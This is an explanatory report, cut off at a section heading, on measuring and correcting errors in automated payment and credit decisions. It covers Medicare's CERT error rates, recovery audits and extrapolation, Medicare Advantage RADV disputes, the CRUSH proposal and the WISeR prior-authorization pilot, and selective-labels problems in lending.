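With the numbers above, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, which is the true 2 percent. But the result is sensitive to f. If f could be anywhere from 4 to 6 percent, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 3.1 down to 0.8 percent. When errors are rare, the institution may learn more by spending money on better reviews than on more cases.

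Medicare's improper payment rate for 2011 was 9.9 percent before CMS allowed for records that arrived late and appeals that providers won, and 8.6 percent afterwards. The adjustment removed about an eighth of the money that reviewers had first counted as improper.

Auditors can also be too lenient, as they were at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and the reported rate then comes out too low.

### Medicare's annual audit

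CMS has measured improper payments in fee-for-service Medicare through Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) since 2003, when it took over the measurement from the inspector general of its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). The inspector general had used only about 6,000 claims a year, enough to estimate a national rate but not separate rates by contractor or type of service. GAO reviewed the new method for Congress and concluded in *Medicare Payment* (2006) that it was adequate for estimating the national rate.

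One company designs the sample and another reviews the claims, according to Palmetto GBA's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Question and Answer Fact Sheet*, a guide from one of the payment contractors. The sample includes claims that the contractors refused as well as claims they paid. For fiscal 2025, CMS drew 49,061 claims and based its estimates on 37,651. That year, CMS permanently cut the number for review from 50,000 to 37,500, according to CGS Medicare's notice to providers, *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Program*.

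Medical equipment makes up about 2 percent of spending but 23 percent of the reviewed claims, because CMS stratifies the sample to get a usable estimate for a small category with many errors.

Under CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, the review company asks the provider for medical records. The provider has 45 days to send them, though the program can grant more time. Reviewers then judge whether the claim met Medicare's rules on coverage, coding and payment. A payment is improper if, based on the records submitted, the contractor should have refused all or part of the claim or paid a different amount.

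Of the 24,974 items billed by doctors, laboratories and other Part B providers in the 2025 sample, only 30 had previously received routine or complex review, the two CMS categories that involve staff. The CERT rate for Part B therefore covers payments made almost entirely by software.

Most of the errors that CERT reviewers find are not software faults. The reviewers find them in the patient's records, but the payment software receives only a billing code and a diagnosis. The federal government's public scorecard for the program, *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS)*, attributes all $27.9 billion of overpayments in 2025 to a failure to obtain information needed to check the payment beforehand.

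### What the Medicare audit found

| Fiscal year | Claims submitted | Improper payment rate | Estimated amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | July 2022 to June 2023 | 7.66% | $31.70 billion |
| 2025 | July 2023 to June 2024 | 6.55% | $28.83 billion |
| 2026 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 7.32% | $33.96 billion |

The first two results come from CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026). CMS released the third in November 2026, and Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026) gives the exact figures. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* also attributes them to CMS but rounds them to 7.3 percent and $34.0 billion.

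The 2025 rate was statistically lower than the 2024 rate, according to the scorecard, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The rise of 0.77 points in 2026 is less certain. If the 2026 estimate has about the same margin of error as the 2025 estimate, the difference between them has a margin of roughly 0.85 points, so the rate may not have risen. CMS missed its target of 6.45 percent.

For 2025, reviewers gave these reasons for the errors:

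| Reason | Share of improper payments | Estimated amount |
|---|---|---|
| Records insufficient | 53.0% | $15.3 billion |
| No records | 12.0% | $3.5 billion |
| Treatment not medically necessary | 15.3% | $4.4 billion |
| Wrong billing code | 11.1% | $3.2 billion |
| Other | 8.5% | $2.5 billion |

Missing or inadequate records thus account for 65 percent of the total. In those cases the reviewers could not tell whether the payment was right. The other reasons account for about $10 billion, or 2.3 percent of spending. The error rate would therefore be about 2.3 percent if every poorly documented claim was justified, and 6.6 percent if none was. CMS could not narrow that range by auditing more claims.

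In claims for heart valve replacements, the most common problem was that the hospital did not supply the surgeon's office notes from before the operation. For hip and knee replacements, reviewers more often objected that the patient did not need to be admitted. They found errors in 38 percent of the hip and knee claims they examined.

Error rates also differ by type of claim, which helps CMS choose which claims to check before paying. The 2025 error rate, measured in dollars, was 24.1 percent for medical equipment, 11.8 percent for skilled nursing facilities and 3.1 percent for inpatient hospital care. Within hospital care, the rate was 17.8 percent for stays of up to one day and 1.3 percent for stays of more than five days. CMS put improper payments for the shortest stays at $1.7 billion, before allowing for outpatient rebilling. Under the cost rule, a reviewer with time for one hospital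 claim should usually pick a short stay.

None of these figures measures fraud. A payment can be improper because an honest doctor forgot to sign a form, and a laboratory that bills for a test it never ran may pass the review if it also fakes the records. CMS acknowledges that some of the payments it counts as correct could be fraudulent, and KFF notes that nobody has an estimate of how much fraud costs Medicare.

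The improper payment rates for Medicare Advantage measure errors in what CMS pays insurers, not how often insurers pay doctors wrongly or refuse patients' care. CMS estimates that 6.09 percent of its payments to Advantage insurers were improper in 2025, and KFF gives 5.7 percent for 2026. Most of the 2025 errors arose because an insurer's records did not support the diagnoses that determine its monthly payment.

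### The 10 percent limit

The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires agencies to report improper payments every year for programs at significant risk of them. Each estimate must be below 10 percent. The estimate for fee-for-service Medicare was last above this level in 2016, at 11 percent.

The law separates improper payments from *unknown payments*, which an agency cannot classify because documents are missing. The 2025 scorecard lists no unknown payments for fee-for-service Medicare and counts undocumented payments as overpayments, although much of Medicare's total seems to fit the definition of unknown. This classification does not affect compliance, because the 10 percent limit applies to the two categories together.

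HHS OIG's *Department of Health and Human Services Met Many Requirements* (2026) reports an accounting firm's check of the department's compliance for fiscal 2025. Fee-for-service Medicare met every requirement that applied to it. Head Start, a preschool program for low-income families, failed the requirement to keep its rate below 10 percent, with a rate of 10.29 percent. Medicare Advantage's rate was below 10 percent, but the program failed because the rate had risen from the year before.

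The limit is a poor guide to whether a program can do without prior review. It doesn't account for how much a mistake costs or whether anyone can repair it. For fee-for-service Medicare, 10 percent of spending would be about $44 billion. The government's guidance also uses a *tolerable rate*, the lowest rate an agency can reach without disproportionately increasing another risk, such as delays for patients. This is much closer to the cost rule, but CMS has never set a tolerable rate for fee-for-service Medicare.

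### Mortgage lenders' quality control

Mortgage lenders in the United States audit loans at two points. Many sell their loans to Fannie Mae, a government-controlled company that can make a lender buy back a loan that broke its rules. Fannie Mae therefore explains in its *Selling Guide* how lenders should check their work. Lenders usually make these loans using both a recommendation from underwriting software and work by their own staff, so defects in the loans are not purely software errors.

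Fannie Mae tightened these requirements in 2023. Each month, a lender had to review a sample of loans before funding them. The sample had to equal at least 10 percent of the number of loans closed the previous month, or 750 loans if the lender was very large. After closing, the lender had to audit a random sample, either 10 percent of its loans or a smaller number chosen by a valid statistical method. Reviewers recheck the borrower's income, employment and assets and look for debts that the application left out. Fannie Mae shortened the deadline for completing the whole cycle from 120 to 90 days after the month of closing.

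ACES Quality Management, a company that sells audit software to lenders and publishes their pooled results, found critical defects in roughly 1 to 2 percent of the loans reviewed in 2023 and 2024. A critical defect is one serious enough to make the loan ineligible for sale or insurance. This rate can't be compared with Medicare's because it is a share of loans rather than dollars and excludes less serious defects.

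Auditing a fixed percentage of loans gives small lenders very little information. At 10 percent, a lender that closes 200 loans a month would audit 20. If 1.5 percent of its loans have critical defects, the sample will contain none in about three months out of four. Even a full year of audits, 240 loans, gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, as large as the defect rate itself. A lender with 20,000 loans a month would audit 2,000, more than enough for a precise monthly estimate.

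If the lender picks loans at random for review before funding, it can compare their defect rate after closing with that of loans nobody reviewed. The difference measures how many defects prior review removes, provided that the later auditors don't know which loans were reviewed before funding.

### Stopping early and using software to grade

An auditor who plans 625 reviews and finds 30 errors in the first 50 hardly needs the other 575. But stopping whenever the running result looks convincing makes the ordinary 95 percent interval unreliable, because that interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor who recalculates it after every case has many chances to be misled by an unlucky run.

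*Sequential audits* solve this with stopping rules that allow for repeated looks. Abraham Wald developed the classic version for inspecting military goods in the Second World War. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether its error rate is closer to an acceptable 2 percent or an unacceptable 7 percent, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a mistake either way. Under Wald's rule, it can stop and accept the error rate after 57 cases without an error. Each error adds about 24 correct cases to that requirement, and the insurer can stop and reject the error rate if it finds three errors among the first 18 cases.

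On average, this audit takes roughly 100 cases if the true rate is 2 percent and 80 if it is 7 percent. A fixed sample with the same reliability takes about 170. The reduction is largest when the rate is clearly good or bad, while a rate in between can take longer to settle. Stopping early also gives a less precise estimate of the rate, so the method is better suited to deciding whether to suspend automatic payment than to preparing an annual report.

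Software can also grade the cases. A language model might read every paid claim and mark the ones it thinks are wrong, but its error count is no more reliable than the model. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the count with a smaller random sample that people check:

estimated rate = machine's rate on all cases + average of (human result − machine result) on the sample

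Each result is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct payment. If the model marks 9 percent of all claims as wrong, and in the sample that humans also reviewed it marks 2 percentage points more claims as wrong than they do, the estimated error rate is 7 percent.

The gain depends on how often the model and the reviewers agree. If they disagree on 2 percent of cases and the model has graded a very large number of cases, a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 190 human reviews instead of 625. A model that is little better than guessing saves no reviews, but the estimate remains sound as long as the cases humans review are chosen at random.

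The reviewers must not see the model's grades, or automation bias will lead them to defer to those grades instead of judging the payments independently. Any mistakes the reviewers make also affect the estimate, as in an ordinary audit. If the grading model misses the same kind of error as the software that made the payments, only the human sample can reveal it. A sample of 190 cases is even more likely than one of 625 to miss an error that affects one payment in 10,000.

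## Recovering money paid in error

Random audits recover almost none of the money lost to wrong approvals, so auditors who want to recover more audit claims they already suspect. They must then get the money back from someone who may have spent it long ago.

### From a suspicious claim to a repayment

Medicare's auditors start with software that searches paid claims for signs of error, such as two bills for one operation or a clinic that bills for long appointments far more often than nearby clinics do. Sometimes the auditor can confirm the error from the claim alone. Otherwise the auditor asks the clinic for the patient's records, and a nurse or coding specialist compares them with Medicare's rules.

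If the reviewer finds an overpayment, the auditor explains the finding to the clinic, which has a short time to discuss it. The payment contractor then sends a demand. If the clinic neither pays nor appeals, the contractor starts deducting the debt from the clinic's new claims on the 41st day. An appeal filed within 30 days postpones the deductions, but the clinic owes interest if it loses.

Deducting overpayments from future payments works well for a hospital that will bill Medicare again next week, but it recovers nothing from a company that has stopped billing. KFF describes two people who ran seven medical equipment companies and pleaded guilty in May 2026 to a $34.8 million fraud. They had billed Medicare for thousands of braces, some for patients who had neither requested nor needed them, and moved the billing from company to company to evade payment suspensions. The share of the loss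 that a correction undoes, *r* in the cost rule, can be close to 1 for an honest hospital and close to zero for a deliberate cheat.

### Recovery audit contractors

Medicare's *recovery audit contractors* are private firms that work for a contingency fee, usually between 9 and 18 percent of the overpayments they recover. They also earn a fee for finding underpayments. If a provider wins on appeal, the firm must return its fee.

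CMS limits what these firms can examine. They can't reopen a claim more than three years after Medicare paid it. They have only six months from the date of service to review whether a hospital should have admitted a patient, if the hospital billed promptly. CMS also caps how many records they can request. For hospitals and other facilities, the cap starts at 0.5 percent of the claims Medicare paid them the year before and rises for those with many errors.

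The program peaked in fiscal 2013, when it collected about $3.65 billion in overpayments. CMS then barred the auditors from reviewing most short hospital stays while it introduced a new admission rule, and by fiscal 2016 collections had fallen to about $404 million. That was about 1 percent of the $41 billion that CMS estimated in improper fee-for-service Medicare payments that year. Even the 2013 total would be only about 11 percent of the estimate for 2026.

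The two amounts measure somewhat different things, since the estimate includes underpayments and many payments that would have been justified if a missing document had been provided. Some of the money collected is also returned. Hospitals appealed so many findings about admissions that in 2014 CMS offered to settle the pending cases for 68 percent of the disputed amount.

A contingency fee gives auditors a reason to look for errors, but mainly large ones. Reading the file for a $100 claim takes about as long as reading the file for a $10,000 claim. At a fee of 12 percent, an auditor who shows that the whole payment was wrong earns $12 on the small claim and $1,200 on the large one. A provider could therefore overbill on thousands of small claims without any of them being worth an auditor's time.

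### Extrapolation

In *extrapolation*, auditors estimate the overpayment in a whole set of claims from the errors in a random sample, then demand that amount back. In Medicare, fraud investigators and the HHS inspector general use it more than the recovery auditors do.

Suppose a clinic has submitted 10,000 claims of the same kind. Auditors draw 100 at random and find an average overpayment of $80 per claim, counting correct claims as zero, with a standard deviation of $200. The best single estimate of the total is

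10,000 × $80 = $800,000

Another sample of 100 would give a different average. The standard error, which measures how much the average tends to vary between samples, is $200 ÷ √100, or $20. The lower limit of a one-sided 90 percent confidence interval lies 1.28 standard errors below the average, which supports a demand of

10,000 × ($80 − 1.28 × $20) = $544,000

The errors in the sample itself add up to only $8,000, so extrapolation makes the demand 68 times larger.

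CMS tells its contractors to demand the lower limit in most cases. If they demanded the $800,000, the clinic would pay too much in about half of samples, compared with only about one in ten with the lower limit.

This method also reduces the amount auditors can demand when their sample is small. If they reviewed 400 claims and found the same average and spread, they could demand $672,000. The 300 extra reviews would bring in $128,000, or about $427 each, which is probably more than they cost.

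The one-in-ten figure assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve. When most claims are correct and a few contain large overpayments, as in this example, the real risk to the clinic is usually lower. When nearly every claim is wrong, it can be higher. Congress lets Medicare contractors extrapolate only when a provider has a sustained or high level of payment error, or kept making mistakes after the contractor tried to educate it. Contractors are therefore more likely to use the method where the risk to the provider can exceed one in ten.

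The clinic cannot appeal the decision that its error level is high enough, but it can contest almost everything else. The most direct way is to dispute individual findings, because each one represents 100 claims. If the clinic proves that a $500 finding was mistaken, the demand falls by about $44,000. It can also hire a statistician to check whether the auditors included claims that did not belong, ignored underpayments, or kept too few notes to repeat the random selection. Objecting that 100 claims are too few is a weaker argument, because the lower limit already reduces the demand to allow for an imprecise sample.

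### Diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

The largest dispute over extrapolation is about the diagnoses that determine how much CMS pays Medicare Advantage insurers. In *risk adjustment data validation* (RADV) audits, CMS checks whether medical records support those diagnoses. KFF puts improper payments to these insurers at $23.9 billion for 2026.

Suppose CMS samples 200 of a plan's 100,000 members and finds an average overpayment of $300 per member. The insurer repays $60,000 if CMS recovers only the errors in the sample, but extrapolating to all members gives an estimate of $30 million, before any deduction for sampling error.

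On February 1, 2023, CMS adopted a rule allowing such extrapolation, as the court recounts in *Humana Inc. v. Becerra*. The rule applied to payments from 2018 onward. CMS also decided not to make a deduction known as the *fee-for-service adjuster*. Insurers say they are owed this deduction because CMS sets its prices using fee-for-service claims, which also contain unsupported diagnoses.

An invented example shows their reasoning. Suppose 100 fee-for-service patients have diabetes listed on their claims, but only 90 have the disease, and those 90 cost an extra $3,000 each. The extra cost averages $2,700 per listed diagnosis, so CMS pays insurers that amount for each one. An insurer with the same error rate receives $270,000 for 100 listed diagnoses, exactly the extra cost of its 90 diabetic members. If CMS then takes back $27,000 for the ten unsupported diagnoses, the insurer has $27,000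 less than those members' extra cost.

On this reasoning, CMS should recover only for errors above the fee-for-service rate. CMS first replied with a 2018 study that found no such bias in its payments. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that CMS relied on different reasons in the 2023 rule. CMS argued that the legal requirement for equivalent payments in the two programs does not apply to audit recoveries, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *HHS appeals decision that struck down Medicare Advantage audit final rule*.

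In September 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in northern Texas threw out the rule because CMS had not properly notified the industry of its change of reasons, Healthcare Dive reports. The government appealed that November. On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed the policy again. CMS would extrapolate from 2018 onward without an adjuster, and could draw smaller samples from subgroups of a plan's members, according to Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026).

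CMS began auditing the 2018 payments in November 2024 and expects to issue the first findings by the end of 2026. By then, insurers will have held any overpayments for about eight years. Legal 500 expects further delay because insurers are likely to dispute the renewed proposal.

### Why repayment alone does not deter

Suppose a cheat gains *G* from a false claim. Auditors check the claim with probability *a* and, if they do, the cheat must repay G plus a penalty *F*. The expected profit is

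(1 − a)G − aF

This falls below zero only when

a > G / (G + F)

With no penalty, the right side equals 1, so cheating pays unless auditors check every claim. With a penalty equal to the gain, they must check more than half. If they check only 0.5 percent of claims, the starting cap on record requests for hospitals, the penalty must exceed 199 times the gain. The formula holds only if auditors recognize every false claim they check. If forged records fool them half the time, they have to check twice as many.

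Under the US False Claims Act, a provider can owe three times the government's loss plus roughly $14,000 or more for each false claim. For a $100 claim, this penalty lowers the audit probability needed for deterrence to about 0.7 percent. But the government must prove that the provider knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Recovery auditors do not try to prove this, so a provider that bills aggressively but plausibly usually risks little more than repayment and legal fees.

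Extrapolation increases the amount a clinic may have to repay because one audit can cover thousands of claims, but without a penalty it still does not deter overbilling. In the $800,000 example, a clinic that repays the lower limit returns 68 percent of the estimated overpayment, so it could expect to keep about a third even if it knew it would be audited.

Refusing a false claim before payment has the same weakness. The cheat ends up with nothing, just as if he had been paid and then repaid everything, so without a penalty he can keep submitting false claims at little risk. Refusing the claim does protect the insurer better, because the insurer no longer has to find him while he still has the money.

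### Prepayment review

In 2016, GAO compared Medicare's claim reviewers and found that CMS lacked reliable figures on how much prepayment review saved, so nobody could tell whether it was better value than recovering money afterwards. GAO still recommended that CMS ask Congress to let recovery auditors review claims before payment, as they had already done in an experiment. Congress would have to change how the auditors were paid, because the law required Medicare to pay them from recovered overpayments and a claim that is never paid leaves nothing to recover. HHS rejected the recommendation and pointed to its work on prior authorization and stricter enrollment checks.

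Ten years later, prepayment review was still rare. In an opinion reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026), GAO notes that only a small percentage of Medicare claims receive it and that CMS pays the payment contractors based on what the reviews cost them. This arrangement gives a contractor no financial reason to refuse a claim, but also none to find an error that a colleague would have missed.

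Savings from refusing claims are also harder to measure than recoveries, which show up as deposits. A reviewer who refuses a $10,000 claim has saved that much only if the clinic doesn't resend it with better records and the patient doesn't need another treatment instead. According to KFF, CMS estimates that all its work against improper payments saved Medicare $41.9 billion in fiscal 2025, more than $22 for every dollar spent. That is more than the $28.8 billion in errors it estimated for fee-for-service Medicare that year. Both figures can be correct because prevented payments count toward the savings but aren't included in the error estimate.

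### The CRUSH proposal

In November 2026 CMS proposed a rule under which it would rely even less on recovering money after paying it. The rule, Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare (CRUSH), covers Medicare, Medicaid (the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes) and the public marketplaces for private insurance. "For too long, the system has paid first and asked questions later," CMS's chief operating officer, Kim Brandt, said in a statement quoted in Home Health Care News' *CMS Releases CRUSH Proposed Rule Following Home-Based Care Advocacy* (2026).

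The proposal deals more with who may bill than with individual claims. CMS could refuse or revoke a provider's enrollment if it cannot confirm who owns the business, or if it finds an "undue risk" of fraud, waste or abuse. States would have to check electronic records of home visits before paying for Medicaid home care. Medicare Advantage insurers would have to report suspected fraud from 2028 and, from 2030, could pay only providers enrolled in traditional Medicare.

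Revoking a provider's right to bill penalizes it beyond repayment. A provider that expects to earn $1 million from Medicare next year would lose far more than the $100 it gained from one padded claim. Brandt (2026) told Congress in March that CMS had revoked the billing rights of 5,586 providers and suppliers. CMS also suspended $5.7 billion in suspected fraudulent Medicare payments in 2025, according to Medical Economics (2026), though some of that money may turn out to be owed to the providers.

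CMS expects CRUSH to save close to $90 billion from 2027 to 2036 and to cost about $379 million. Legal 500's *CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule Builds On New Exclusion And Enrollment Authorities* (2026) warns that the proposal could catch providers that follow every rule, because it would remove almost every factor that now limits CMS's discretion. Two associations of nursing homes and assisted living providers want more targeted enforcement that protects continuity of care. They have a stake in weaker enforcement, but a mistaken revocation does stop every payment to a provider, and its patients may have to find another provider.

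CRUSH also keeps much of the practice of recovering money after it has been paid. The proposal includes the renewed plan to extrapolate from Medicare Advantage audits, which covers payments CMS made as long ago as 2018. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) gives January 19, 2027 as the deadline for comments, so none of this is final.

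### WISeR

The WISeR pilot goes further, often reviewing a treatment before it happens. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. It covers 13 services, including back injections and nerve stimulators. CMS had some reason to expect savings, as its notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites evidence that earlier prior authorization programs significantly reduced spending on the services they covered.

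One company handles each state. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the company should usually decide a request within three days, or two if delay could seriously endanger the patient. Software can approve a request by itself, but a human clinician must review every refusal before it is issued.

CMS solved the fee problem that GAO identified in 2016 by paying the companies a share of the spending they prevent. It bases the payment on the average cost of the service in the region and pays nothing for a refusal that the company or an appeal later reverses. The share can reach 25 percent, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, which also reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

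Recovery auditors also lose their fee when a provider wins an appeal, but a hospital facing a large demand has the money and staff to fight it. A patient who cannot get an injection may simply give up, and the company can then be paid for a refusal that was never tested on appeal. CMS responds that it audits the companies' decisions, can expel inaccurate companies, and makes them pay for unlimited resubmissions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS to obtain internal records, considers the financial penalty weak. It found that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

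#### Approvals

CMS had published no comprehensive results by June 2026, when members of Congress complained in a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). The available approval figures count different things:

- In Texas, 62 percent of requests succeeded on first submission and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures describe the same requests, more than half of those that failed at first later succeeded.
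- In Oklahoma, the head of the vendor Humata told KFF Health News that 88 percent of requests get an immediate yes when the clinical data support approval. That leaves out the requests that the company considers unsupported, so it is not an overall approval rate.
- In Washington, the vendor Virtix approved just 47 percent of the requests it had decided through March 30, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.
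- In Ohio, the vendor Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

Washington's low approval rate may be alarming, but it does not prove that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose these services believing that providers often misused them. Innovaccer's plan carried the opposite risk, that of wrong approvals. If the company followed it, Ohio's doctors had to submit paperwork for a check that could not stop any of them. EFF reports that two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months.

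#### Delays

CMS told members of Congress that early data showed decisions taking from less than a day to about three days, but internal records show longer waits. On February 6, CMS wrote to the New Jersey vendor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). One request in the records EFF obtained went unanswered for 83 days.

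In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Sen. Cantwell's office, which opposes the pilot, published the results. Part of the disagreement is about which delays to count. The members of Congress say that CMS seems to count only the time until the company decides, and that doctors then wait for a tracking number before they can submit a claim.

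Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS center in charge of WISeR, says the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, he adds that CMS is resolving a payment backlog in Arizona and acknowledges that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. After Virtix missed its deadlines, CMS ordered it in June to submit a corrective plan. Hanson points out that CMS's letters to the companies do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

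#### Fewer procedures

The best evidence on the pilot's effect comes from a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, relative to the other states, back injections fell by 15.0 percent and the remaining services by 19.5 percent in the first six months.

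According to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, procedures that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no real drop, so the approval requirement probably caused the decline in the procedures it covered. The drop in back injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, which suggests that some of the early decline came from confusion and backlogs. The drop in the other covered services barely changed.

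An insurer can easily mistake such a decline for savings. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News about a patient who went to the hospital for more expensive care while waiting for approval of a back procedure. An Oklahoma rancher who already drives two and a half hours for his injections said he might go to Kansas, where the pilot does not apply and Medicare would still pay. Neprash says the study cannot show whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary.

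## Finding wrong refusals that nobody contests

A drop in back injections does not show how many patients went without one they needed. To find out, someone would have to reassess the refused requests. Institutions seldom do this, because there is no payment to audit after a refusal, and no appeal to review if the patient gives up.

Wrong refusals are in one respect harder to identify in lending than in insurance. An insurer that wrongly refused a scan still has the medical records, so a careful reader can work out what it should have decided. A refused loan application may show whether the applicant met the lender's rules, but it cannot show whether she would have repaid a loan she never received. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) draws the same distinction between outcomes that exist but are hidden and outcomes that occur only after acceptance.

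### A lender that sees only the loans it made

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. An institution sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, so it can check its judgment only on them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail decisions, which Lakkaraju and colleagues studied in 2017. A court can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him.

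Suppose a lender's software approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of those borrowers default. The lender's records show that 95 percent of its loans were sound. The 300 people refused include 100 self-employed applicants whose income the software misread. Only five of those 100 would have defaulted, the same rate as among the lender's borrowers. Of the other 200, 80 would have defaulted.

The software was right about 75 percent of the 1,000 applicants, counting the 665 who repaid and the 85 refused applicants who would have defaulted. Not all of the other 250 decisions were mistakes, since a lender can reasonably turn down a group in which 40 percent default. But the self-employed applicants were as safe as the people the software accepted, and the repayment records would look the same if it had misread none of the self-employed applicants.

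Retraining the software on the loans it approved can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which everyone the model accepts turns out well, so the new data always confirm the model, and retraining pushes it to the most extreme setting available.

The unseen group can be much larger than the visible one. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an online lender, which show 53,367 loans issued in 2012, of which 16 percent defaulted. The lender rejected 337,277 applications that year, more than six for every loan. The data on the two groups also differ, because the records give the amount requested for refused applicants but the amount lent, which the lender may have reduced, for borrowers.

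### Estimating what refused borrowers would have done

Lenders have long tried to fill this gap with *reject inference*, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid. In the simplest version, the lender fits a model to its past loans and applies it to refused applicants. This assumes that a refused applicant with a given income, credit score and debt would repay as often as an approved one with the same figures. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested this kind of assumption in 2004 and found it held only under narrow conditions.

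A loan officer may refuse an applicant because of something she noticed in an interview but didn't record, so two applicants with similar files can be quite different risks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the decision-maker had such extra information, the records may narrow the answer only to a range. A single answer requires that nothing unrecorded influenced the choice and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

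When software uses only recorded data, all the factors behind a refusal are on record. But if it refuses everyone below a cutoff, the lender has no loans from that range to learn from, and can only estimate how those applicants would have repaid by guessing that the pattern above the cutoff continues below it.

More elaborate statistics may not help. A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. A 2013 study adjusted its estimates to account for the applicants the bank had turned down. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), by one of that study's authors, reproduces the analysis and concludes that the data do not identify the bias the adjustment was meant to correct.

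Researchers can also mistake a score's agreement with past refusals for evidence that the refusals were correct. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit score for small Malaysian businesses, built from data on approved applicants. The researchers applied it to 264 refused applicants, found none in the low-risk category and inferred that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk. But they had no repayment records for any of the 264, so the result shows only that the score agreed with the earlier decisions.

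### Lending to a few of them anyway

The most reliable way to learn whether refused applicants would repay is to lend to a random sample of them. If the lender in the example approved 300 random people whom its software would have refused, it could expect five defaults among about 100 self-employed borrowers and about 80 among the other 200. With five defaults in 100 loans, the 95 percent interval for the default rate runs from about 2 to 11 percent, which is precise enough to show that the software is wrong about the self-employed.

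If each loan were $2,000 and defaulters repaid nothing, the test would cost $170,000, less the interest from everyone else. The lender can reduce this cost by giving applicants just below the cutoff a higher chance of approval than those far below it, and weighting the results to account for the difference.

Borrowers bear some of the cost, because eighty-five people would end up with a debt they could not repay. A responsible lender would leave out anyone who plainly cannot afford the loan, but would then learn nothing about them. The test also has to use ordinary loan terms, because people may repay a small, cheap trial loan more reliably than the one they asked for.

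Sometimes a lender gets this information without seeking it. If it assigns applications to loan officers at random, lenient officers will approve some people whom stricter colleagues would have refused, and the lender can see how those people repay. A lender that replaces all its officers with one model loses this variation in strictness and may need to create some deliberately.

Random approval is of little use to an insurer because paying for a scan does not show whether the policy covered it. The insurer can usually find that out by reading the file.

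### Reading refused files again

A *second look* is a review of a refused file by someone who did not make the original decision. In the lending example, a reviewer with the tax returns would soon notice that the software had misread the incomes of self-employed people, but she would not find out whether the lender's income rule was too strict.

An institution has to review a random sample of all its refusals to measure how common wrong ones are. Many would instead review the refusals closest to the cutoff, where they expect the most mistakes. This is a good way to find people to approve after all, but it can miss sound applicants who fall far below the cutoff because their income was badly misread.

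A reviewer can look for discrimination by comparing refused applicants from one group with approved applicants from another who were no better qualified. If a lender refused a Black applicant with a credit score of 662 and approved a white applicant with a score of 655 and more debt, the lender should be able to explain why.

This comparison is better at exposing unequal treatment by employees than bias in a model. A fixed model always gives the same answer for two files that match on all of its inputs, so the reviewer should look at what employees did before and after it ran. Perhaps an employee phoned one applicant about a missing pay slip but let the other's application fail, or overrode the software for only one of them.

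Lenders therefore test the models as well. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Lenders typically rate each model by risk and check whether any of its inputs stands in for race or another protected trait. They then test whether the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, produce worse results for some groups. The methods vary widely between firms.

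Lenders often have to do this without knowing an applicant's race. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited 125,345 applicants to an online lender, including those it refused, and inferred their race and gender. The researchers ran the analysis twice, first using the estimated probabilities as weights and then assigning each person to the most likely group, to see whether the choice affected the results.

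Black and colleagues found that supervision was the main force behind this work. US financial regulators can inspect a lender's files whether or not they suspect anything, while the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. That difference is decisive when nobody contests a refusal. But the legal basis for testing models has become less certain. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for unequal effects from its main rule on credit discrimination, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law covers such effects.

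### The 2022 study of Medicare Advantage refusals

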